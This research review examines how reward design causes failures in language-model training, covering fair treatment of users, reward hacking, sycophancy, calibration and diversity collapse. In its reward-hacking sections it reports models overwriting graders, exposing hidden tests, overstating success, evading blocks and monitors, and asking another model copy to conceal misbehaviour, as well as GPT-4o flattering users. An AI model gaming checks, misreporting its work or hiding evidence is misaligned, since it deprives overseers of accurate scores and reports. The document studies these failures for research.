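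Lexicographic rewards address a different problem, in which one value has absolute priority over another. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of one particular outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The reward then needs two numbers. The agent first minimises the probability of that outcome and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. Lexicographic rewards don't help with incomparable values, because they still rank every pair of options.

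In a finite environment, a single reward number can be enough to find the best policy. If any two policies that make no random choices either have the same probability of disaster or differ by at least one in a million, and their ordinary rewards differ by at most 10, a penalty of more than 10 million for disaster gives the right optimum. It still misranks some mixed policies whose risks differ by less than one in a million. Whether a designer should want avoiding disaster to take absolute priority is less clear. Nearly every useful answer carries some tiny risk, so ties in risk would be rare and the model would almost never take usefulness into account.

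### Treating like users alike

A model that adapts to its users can treat them differently when it shouldn't. Suppose John and Amanda ask for advice on negotiating a salary, in separate conversations that are identical except for the name. The designer would accept advice to make a bold opening demand or a modest one, as long as both get the same advice.

This is the same-action task with two names instead of two decision points. A score that rates each conversation separately cannot require equal treatment without also specifying what that treatment is.

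The designer can avoid the problem by deciding that bold advice is better and scoring it higher for both users. The optimal policy then treats them equally, but training may not find that policy. One flawed policy might give John good advice and Amanda bad advice, while another gives both of them bad advice. Scoring each conversation separately ranks the first policy higher. A strict egalitarian would rank the second higher, though many philosophers object that the second policy is better for neither user.

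Hiding the name from the model guarantees equal treatment in this example. It works less well when the task needs the name, as in writing a cover letter, or when the user's dialect or hobbies carry much the same information.

#### Scoring conversations together

Another way round the limit is to score the two conversations as a pair, with 1 point for matching advice, as with tabs and spaces. If John gets bold advice with probability p and Amanda with probability q, the expected score is

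pq + (1−p)(1−q).

But this score depends on predictability as well as equal treatment. A model that gives John and Amanda each bold advice half the time treats them equally and scores 0.5, while one that gives bold advice to John 90% of the time and to Amanda 80% of the time treats them less equally but scores 0.74.

Scoring four conversations together fixes this. Let x₁ and x₂ be the results of two conversations with John, and y₁ and y₂ the results of two with Amanda, where 1 stands for bold advice and 0 for modest. The penalty

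(x₁ − y₁)·(x₂ − y₂)

has an average of (p − q)², because the conversations are independent. It is zero on average exactly when the two users have the same chance of bold advice, whatever that chance is. A designer can add a separate score for the quality of each answer.

Larger batches reduce the noise, but small differences remain hard to detect. With 32 conversations for each name and rates near 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Averaging the gap over many questions before squaring it would reduce the error, but bolder advice for John on one question could then cancel bolder advice for Amanda on another. The designer also has to choose which features to compare, because a batch score for boldness would miss a difference in accuracy or tone.

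#### Differences between users in practice

In a 2024 study, OpenAI used a language model to compare large numbers of ChatGPT's answers when only the user's name changed. It found no difference in overall quality between names associated with different genders or ethnic groups, and reported that fewer than 1% of the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype. These stereotypes were most common in open-ended tasks such as writing stories. A stereotype this rare would often be absent from a training batch of a few dozen conversations.

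Studies of other traits and tasks found larger differences. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT gave models short biographies of the user and found that the models answered less accurately and refused more often when the user had weaker English, had less education or came from outside the United States. Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues reported in 2025 that changing the user's persona barely affected models' scores on a knowledge test but markedly affected the salary they advised the user to ask for.

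A verifier that marks each answer right or wrong already penalises the lower accuracy that Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured, so correcting it does not require a paired score. Unequal salary advice is harder to correct because many figures are defensible for any one person. An annotator who reads only Amanda's conversation cannot know that John was told to ask for more.

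## Failures traced to inaccurate rewards

Suppose a trained model advises Amanda to request a lower salary than it advises John to request. This may happen because scoring conversations separately cannot enforce equal treatment. Or the scores may be wrong because annotators preferred modest advice when they read a woman's name. These faults produce the same behaviour but need different remedies, so working out which matters more requires a way to tell which one caused a given failure.

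### A test for assigning causes

Comparing the scorer used in training with an ideal scorer separates four causes of failure. The ideal scorer would have the complete log of every run and an accurate account of what the designers want, and it would make no mistakes.

| Cause | What happened in training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy error | The ideal scorer would have ranked the bad behaviour below the intended one, but the real scorer did not | A judge that reads only the final message gives full marks to a false claim that the tests passed |
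| Expressivity gap | The scores were right, but no fixed score favours the wanted mix of outputs | Every biography deserves its score, and the model writes only about men |
| Generalisation | The scores were right and the model learned to earn them, but it later met situations that training did not cover | An agent that trained only with versioned backups deletes a folder whose sole backup is a mirror |
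| Optimisation | The scores were right, but training did not find or reinforce the better behaviour | Frans and colleagues' model never wrote a markdown table, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce |

A reviewer can recognise a false claim about the tests from one log, because the claim is wrong whatever the agent does in its other runs. The biographies differ because each is fine on its own and only their proportions are wrong. So if a reviewer can explain what is wrong with a single run, an expressivity gap is seldom the cause of the failure.

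A proxy error may be hard to fix, because people may not know how to build a scorer close to the ideal one. Identifying the error is still useful because a richer objective has to start from the same scores. For example, training on the lowest-scoring tenth of runs will not help if the judge gives the worst runs full marks.

A failure can also have several causes. The best evidence then comes from changing one thing at a time. If correcting the scores removes the failure while the type of objective stays the same, the scores were at fault.

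The test's results sometimes differ from common usage. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example of reward hacking in which a system learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals where the disease was common. The system did much worse on unfamiliar scans. If the training labels were right, as the example suggests, this was a failure of generalisation.

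### Cheating on coding tasks

Programming has the clearest examples of proxy errors. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes several from tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One task asked for a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The scorer compared the program's output with a precomputed correct answer and measured how long the program took. o3's program found the stored answer, returned it and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. In another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its work with one that always reported success. The scorers rewarded a matching output or a reported pass, but METR wanted working programs, and anyone who reads the code can see that o3 didn't write them.

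Misunderstanding does not explain these cases. After o3 proposed the first of these cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. METR also varied the instructions for another task and ran each version 20 times. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, and just as often when METR told it not to cheat. The rate was 70% when METR told it that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, and 95% when METR asked it to use methods the designer had probably intended. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, so the differences from 80% may be due to chance.

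Cheating was rare on most tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on a second set, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. So a faulty scorer does not make every test-taker cheat. People have other reasons to do a task properly, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score.

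METR acknowledges in a footnote that o3 received no training reward from METR's scores, which leaves a gap in this attribution. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in similar training environments, where cheating did raise its reward. If so, o3 learned the habit because of a proxy error in training, and the habit generalised to METR's tests.

The training scores may also have been right. A model that tries to satisfy the user and a model that tries to satisfy the grader earn the same reward as long as the grader is accurate. They behave differently only when the grader makes mistakes, and the failure would then be one of generalisation. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research taught o3 assumptions about what users and graders wanted, then gave it tasks where the two conflicted. o3 favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. This result is predicted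 both by inaccurate rewards and by poor generalisation from accurate ones.

Evidence from training would be more conclusive. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block. He treats the developers' training curves as evidence that successful cheating during training reinforces the habit. This supports METR's account, though the evidence comes from a different company's models.

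#### Newer models

More recent models still cheat. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

The cheating made it hard to measure what the model could do. METR's usual measure is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It calculated this in three ways:

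| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The last row treats cheating the way an unsupervised scorer would, so it gives some idea of how far such a scorer could mislead a training algorithm. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

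Whether a shortcut counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. According to Rogero, Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. The model classified 63% of the successful solutions as having come from finding a known answer. The benchmark's designers wanted to measure problem-solving, so for them the scorer was wrong, but a user with a broken program might be happy that the agent found a published fix.

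Other shortcuts are bad for everyone. Rogero also cites a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring and found severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, in their written reasoning, the agents most often said they joined in to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick it.

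METR's 2025 post recommends treating detected cheating as a fault in the scorer and repairing it. Subtracting points whenever a monitor detects cheating would be simpler, but cheating that the monitor missed would still earn full marks, so training would favour methods that are harder to detect. This would reduce the proxy error but make what remained harder to find.

### Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

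In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

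A weighted sum can reverse its ranking of two answers in this way even if the signals in it stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one. If the two weights add up to 1, the flattering answer scores higher overall once user ratings have a weight of more than 25%. A smaller weight on user ratings would restore the right order, as would a rule that counts them only for answers with an acceptable score on the main signal. Both are fixed trajectory scores, so the designers did not need a new kind of objective.

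This was a proxy error by the test above. OpenAI's guidelines for its models explicitly discourage flattery, and a careful reader can recognise it in a single conversation. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding an error in them.

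The evidence that user ratings caused the problem is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The post describes no experiment that removed only the new reward. Users' tastes also differ, and OpenAI conceded in its first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users.

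In a newer case with more complicated causes, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Responses using this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Their rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward it had designed to encourage the personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

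The designers wanted playful language, not goblins in particular, so the reward contained a proxy error. But training applied this reward only to responses with the Nerdy personality, and the habit generalised, with mentions of goblins rising almost as fast, in relative terms, in responses without it. OpenAI adds that examples used in later training included creature-filled text from earlier models, which reinforced the habit.

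A score that ignores goblins was enough for what OpenAI wanted, so the goblins do not reveal an expressivity gap. Such a score gives training no direct reason to increase them. OpenAI objected to their frequency, and writes that one "little goblin" could be charming. No fixed score can hold goblins at one answer in 500, but OpenAI had no such target. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it needed a written instruction to limit mentions of goblins in OpenAI's coding tool.

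### Guessing and stated confidence

Confident false answers are a more serious problem, and they can be traced mathematically to a specific scoring rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0.

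They propose a penalty for wrong answers. Let t be the confidence above which the designer wants an answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1−p)·t/(1−t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. If the designer wants 90% confidence, the penalty is 9 points. A guess with a 40% chance of being right then scores −5 on average, and an answer with a 95% chance scores +0.5. This is an ordinary score for single answers, so rewarding guesses was a proxy error for any designer who wanted the model to admit ignorance.

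A reward for abstaining can implement the same rule. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a reward of t for "I don't know" sets the same threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that training models with moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly damaging performance, particularly in larger models.

Kalai and colleagues base their argument partly on public benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular ones they examined marked answers only right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers compete on benchmarks and so have reason to choose methods that raise the scores, even though benchmarks are not training rewards. Many verifiers used in training also mark answers only right or wrong.

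Some hallucinations originate in pretraining rather than in the reward. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that would let the model infer them. Changing the reward cannot supply the missing facts, so it can only affect whether the model guesses or admits that it does not know.

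#### Rewarding accurate confidence

A designer may want a model not only to choose between answering and abstaining but also to be calibrated, meaning that when it says it is 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time. A fixed trajectory score can express this goal, because a suitable score for single answers makes calibration optimal, even though nobody can check calibration from a single answer.

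Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since the 1950s. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p·(1−q)² − (1−p)·q² = p² − (q−p)².

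The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals p and negative otherwise, so stating confidence honestly maximizes the reward. The reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong.

This works because the uncertainty is about whether the answer is right, which the policy does not control. A target share of biographies about women, by contrast, is about how the policy randomizes its own outputs.

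Small changes to the reward formula can make it favor wrong answers. One such change replaces the Brier term with another standard forecast score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the true outcome. Reporting honest confidence still earns the best average score for any given answer. But an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer the model knows is wrong, stated with zero confidence, scores 0, so the model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version avoids this problem.

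They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where a full answer requires information from two passages. They first removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions. After training, they tested the models on more HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, with answers grouped by confidence.

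| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

This is a good controlled test of whether the reward caused the calibration error. Both rewards are fixed scores for single responses, and changing from one to the other removed nearly all the error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison puts the first reward at a slight disadvantage, because the model trained on it was not asked to state its confidence until testing. On the other datasets, an error of 0.21 remained even with the better reward. Since the score was right in training, most of that error is probably a failure of generalisation.

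A second network, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, also reduced the calibration error without a change to the reward. The error fell to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but this approach requires training and running two large models.

### Optimising an inaccurate reward model

In these cases designers found out afterwards what was wrong with the score. Researchers can study the same problem in controlled experiments by choosing which scores count as true. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, but those from the large model rose at first, then levelled off and fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

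A reward model can cause this even if it does very well in tests. Suppose ordinary responses are worth 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses uses a convincing trick, such as citing an invented source. These responses are worth 0, but the reward model scores them 1. Its average error on the reference model's responses is only 0.0001.

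If training uses a KL penalty with β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the trick by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, so the trick appears in 69% of responses. The average reward-model score rises from 0.5 to 0.84, while the true average falls to 0.16. At β = 0.1, the trick appears in only 1.5% of responses and does little harm.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. They measured a trained policy's regret, meaning how far its true reward falls short of the best achievable. For a given set of test data, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But however low a developer sets the error limit, there are datasets on which a reward model can meet it and still produce a policy with high regret. In the example, the error of 0.0001 does damage because it comes from one large mistake that training can exploit. The same error would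 be harmless if it came from tiny mistakes spread over all responses.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' analysis of reward errors predicts this kind of loss. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, averaging n reward models brings the result closer to the ideal, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If only one of ten models rewards the trick above, the trick's average score is 0.1 and training avoids it. Averaging does not help if all ten models make the same mistake, which is likely when the annotators found the trick convincing.

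#### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Training can give disappointing results even when the reward ranks every response correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs it orders correctly. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, and that one that gets almost every pair wrong can sometimes do better.

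An accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly, because accuracy ignores the size of the differences between rewards. Suppose one reward model gives three likely responses 0, 0.5 and 1, while another gives them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the responses correctly, but the variance of the second model's rewards is 2,500 times smaller. The policy-gradient update shrinks with this variance. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so the lower bound on that time is about 14 times as high for the second model.

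GRPO would remove this difference because it divides by the standard deviation. But the same reward model may separate one language model's responses well and another's hardly at all, so it can work well for training one and poorly for training the other.

Razin and colleagues confirmed the main predictions with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some experiments, training on an imperfect reward model led to higher true reward than training on the true reward directly. Under the test for causes, the weaker result from the true reward would count as an optimisation failure, though a developer who saw only the final scores might easily have blamed the reward.

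### Why proxy errors are easier to find

Proxy errors explain most of the cases above, at least in part, but the methods researchers use to find failures are more likely to find this kind. On the tasks where o3 cheated most, METR's 2025 search began with runs that had suspiciously high scores, so it could only find runs that had been given too many points. On other tasks, where all scores were capped, METR asked a language model to search the logs for cheating.

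METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for high scores found three cases of cheating and the language model found four, with two cases in common. If the methods were independent, a standard estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. The numbers are too small for much confidence, and METR warns that it may have missed a great deal. Both methods also examine one run at a time, so neither would detect a problem that appears only across runs, such as a model recommending the same excellent novel to everyone.

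This could distort the record severely. Suppose proxy errors and expressivity gaps cause the same number of failures, but reviewers identify half of the failures caused by proxy errors and only 1% of those caused by expressivity gaps. Published cases would then include 50 proxy errors for every expressivity gap. The small number of documented gaps is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. This uneven detection gives no reason to doubt the individual diagnoses, and cheating and flattery would be serious problems even if they were a small share of all failures.

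Investigators who look for proxy errors first add to the bias, because once they find one they have an explanation and may stop there. In the salary example, correcting the annotators' preference for modest advice to women might give bold and modest advice equal scores. The model could then still treat Amanda and John differently, and investigators would find the expressivity gap only if they looked again after the correction.

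Many proxy errors stay hidden too. The published ones are mostly blatant, such as a program that returns a stored answer, while subtle errors that both the scorer and the reviewer miss are never recorded. METR (2026) says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

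Better records would help with some of these failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate how training and deployment led to the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. An incident log would still miss failures that can't be seen in any single run. Finding those requires comparing large numbers of ordinary responses, as OpenAI did when it counted mentions of goblins.

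## Failures that remain when the reward is accurate

Exact verifiers give researchers the best chance of finding expressivity gaps because their verdicts are nearly always right, so inaccurate scores can explain little of what still goes wrong. Researchers have repeatedly found that reinforcement learning still makes a model's attempts more alike, even as it makes the model more accurate on a single attempt.

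### Better single answers, fewer solvable problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared openly available models before and after training with verifiers, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts before training than after it.

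Lucky guesses do not explain the difference. A model that tries often enough will sometimes reach a right answer by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model could solve in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The untrained model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 it had solved, and the trained model did so on 23 of its 25.

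Average accuracy, the usual training objective, can rise despite this loss because gains on easy problems can outweigh losses on hard ones, as in the earlier comparison with pass@8. A score that gave more credit for hard problems could reverse a particular ranking, but no fixed score for single attempts reproduces the whole ranking by pass@k.

There is therefore an expressivity gap, but it can't fully explain the loss. A policy that always solves every problem is the best by both measures, so a training method that reached it would lose nothing. Either the network could not improve on easy problems without getting worse on hard ones, or the training process was at fault. A developer whose users see only one answer may not mind the loss.

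#### Rare solutions and too much training

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the shrinkage to the training process. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy has a higher success rate than the reference model on every problem the reference model sometimes solves. But training works from small samples. If 1% of attempts succeed, 92% of groups of eight contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the same network and may remove the rare solution before training reinforces it.

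To prevent this, Zhou draws eight attempts per problem from the original model. If none succeeds, training on that problem only keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, repeated with three random seeds, this method outperformed ordinary GRPO both when the model had one attempt per problem and when it had 256. Ordinary GRPO's losses were also concentrated on problems the original model rarely solved, as the explanation predicts.

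In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute diversity collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of maths problems, with eight attempts at each. The share of problems with seven or eight successes rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The scorer and the objective were the same throughout, so stopping after five passes would have avoided this part of the decline and lowered single-attempt accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

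They also tried updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. These updates have no correct solution to reinforce, but they can make the failed attempts less likely. On difficult benchmarks, this raised the 256-attempt result above the original model's. Training on problems with more successes caused progressively larger declines.

Chen and colleagues argue that one success in eight attempts shows that the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. That is true if the underlying success rate is one in eight. But the model will also occasionally succeed once in eight attempts on a problem where its success rate is one in a thousand, and it would solve that problem within 256 attempts only 23% of the time. Ignoring every problem with one success would therefore neglect some of the rare solutions that Zhou wants to protect.

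### Whether training can add new solutions

Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model limits what a trained model can solve, since the original could already produce the trained model's reasoning. A fall in the total number of solvable problems does not establish this, because some problems can become solvable even as the total falls. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number became unsolvable.

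Reinforcement learning has also produced gains on problems that the original model seemed almost unable to solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems from one family of puzzles within 128 attempts, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a smaller gain on visual mazes. The original model solved no mazes with two or more turns, even with 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of those with two turns.

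A solution that never appears in 128 attempts may still have a nonzero probability, but finding it by repeated sampling is impractical. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can bring such solutions within reach. However, they come from narrow families of puzzles, so they are weaker evidence about broad training on mathematics or code.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains with both one attempt and 256 attempts for models from three families, but its method includes guidance from a stronger teacher model on problems near or beyond the trained model's limit. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns.

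Studies disagree about the effect of longer training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of solvable problems and prolonged training can widen it, but Chen and colleagues found losses in the later passes. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close the original model is to being able to do the task.

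### Why correct answers become less varied

Variety among correct answers is a clearer case than the number of solvable problems, because a fixed score neither rewards nor penalizes it. The earlier model gives one correct proof 8% of the time and another 2% of the time. With a pass/fail verifier, the objective does not penalize a drift towards one proof, but something other than the objective has to cause the drift.

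#### Frequent answers receive larger updates

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes one cause. It models the policy as a list of adjustable numbers, one for each outcome, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. Under an ordinary gradient update, the number for outcome i changes at the rate

pᵢ·aᵢ,

where pᵢ is the outcome's probability and aᵢ is its advantage. The two proofs have the same advantage, but the first is four times as probable, so its number grows four times as fast. If all wrong answers count as a single outcome, the split changes as follows:

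| Share of answers that are correct | Share of correct answers using the first proof |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 99% | 99% |

The second proof has nearly disappeared by the time accuracy reaches 99%, although the verifier never scored it lower.

The paper goes too far in attributing this to the objective and claiming that it happens with any optimisation algorithm. Another standard update multiplies each probability by exp(step size × advantage) and then rescales. Since the proofs have equal advantages, this update multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the split stays at 80/20. The drift therefore comes from the update rule, and the objective does not correct it.

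The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. This worked well in a small grid world with four equally good regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. The adjusted version covered all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In a four-dimensional version of the task, the distance fell by only about 30%.

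#### The optimum may itself have little variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even perfect optimisation would often produce little variety. They attribute this to the two effects in the biography example: small differences in score become exponential differences in probability, and equal scores preserve the reference model's imbalance.

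This result seems to contradict *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the two define mode collapse differently. The proof shows that every answer keeps a probability above zero, but an answer that appears once in a billion samples meets that condition and adds no useful variety.

To correct the imbalance, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model seldom gives, using the same calculation as the bonus for biographies of women. They report that this made language models' outputs more varied without lowering their quality. But the method equalises the probabilities of individual texts, so a strategy that the model can word in a thousand ways would still be far more common than one it can word in ten.

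Their account explains why a KL penalty doesn't create variety and why variety disappears when scores differ slightly. It does not explain why the number of distinct correct strategies fell during plain GRPO training in Orney and colleagues' experiments. When a verifier scores all correct answers equally, variety below the reference model's suggests that training moved away from the optimum or that developers left out the KL penalty.

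#### The penalty may be the wrong one

Other researchers keep a penalty but change its form. The usual KL divergence, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, so it only lightly penalises dropping an answer that the target distribution includes. Forward KL averages over the target's answers and penalises such omissions heavily. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL. They add a term to GRPO that compares the model's relative probabilities for a group of answers with a target based on those answers' scores. On hard optimisation puzzles, the average quality of solutions relative to a near-optimal solver rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. Better exploration could explain this gain, but quality is not a measure of variety, so the result is indirect evidence.

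GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the diagnosis, showing that the choice between forward and reverse KL changes which distribution is optimal and that either can favour a narrow one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that developers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL. The disagreement is partly about whether the choice of divergence affects how well training approaches a fixed target or changes the target itself.

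*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty is too broad. Forward KL is the sum of three parts, which measure changes in the overall rate of correct answers, in the proportions among correct answers, and in the proportions among wrong ones. Only the second part protects variety among correct answers, so the paper drops the other two. It proves that the best policy is then always correct and keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers, which are 80/20 for the two proofs.

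An ordinary KL penalty cannot achieve both. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the optimal policy with β = 0.5 is right only 45% of the time. With β = 0.1 it is right 99.96% of the time, so the loss of accuracy matters mainly when the penalty is strong.

#### Annotators may prefer familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues point to a proxy error. They argue that annotators prefer typical text, even when it is no better, because people find familiar wording easier to process. In their model, annotators' scores equal the answer's true value plus

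α·log π_ref(y|x),

where α measures the strength of this preference. Substituting this score into the formula for the optimum with a KL penalty raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, and an 80/20 split between equally good answers becomes 94/6.

Their remedy is a prompt that asks for several answers with a probability for each. They report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer, without further training. The model must therefore still be able to produce much of the variety that it doesn't show when asked for one answer.

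### Which experiments separate the accounts

Variety falls even when exact verifiers score the answers instead of annotators, so annotators' tastes are not necessary for the drop. They may still matter in chatbots. Researchers could test this by subtracting the estimated preference for typical text from a chatbot's reward scores and training again with the same objective.

The small test by Nicolicioiu and colleagues also separates the effect of the score from that of the KL penalty. GRPO kept both rewarded groups of actions at every positive β, but self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate how it behaves when shown a correct example, collapsed onto one group at every β. The examples usually came from the more common group, so the training signal favoured answers resembling them even though the verifier scored both groups equally. A stronger KL penalty could not correct this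 bias.

Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar pattern when trained to find paths through graphs. Self-distillation produced the least variety in routes, plain GRPO produced somewhat more, and GRPO with a reward for using different routes produced much more. On a test set with some routes blocked, the self-distilled model solved none of the problems. Variety can therefore matter for accuracy when circumstances change, even if the user wants only one answer.

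The proposed repairs also differ in what they change:

| Suspected cause | Repair | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues too long | Stop early | Only the optimisation |
| Rare solutions go unsampled | Zhou's method of holding hard problems near the original model | The objective on those problems |
| Frequent answers receive larger updates | Divide rewards by current frequency | The objective, through an adaptive reward |
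| The regularised optimum is narrow | GX-Chen and colleagues' bonus for rare good answers | The reward |
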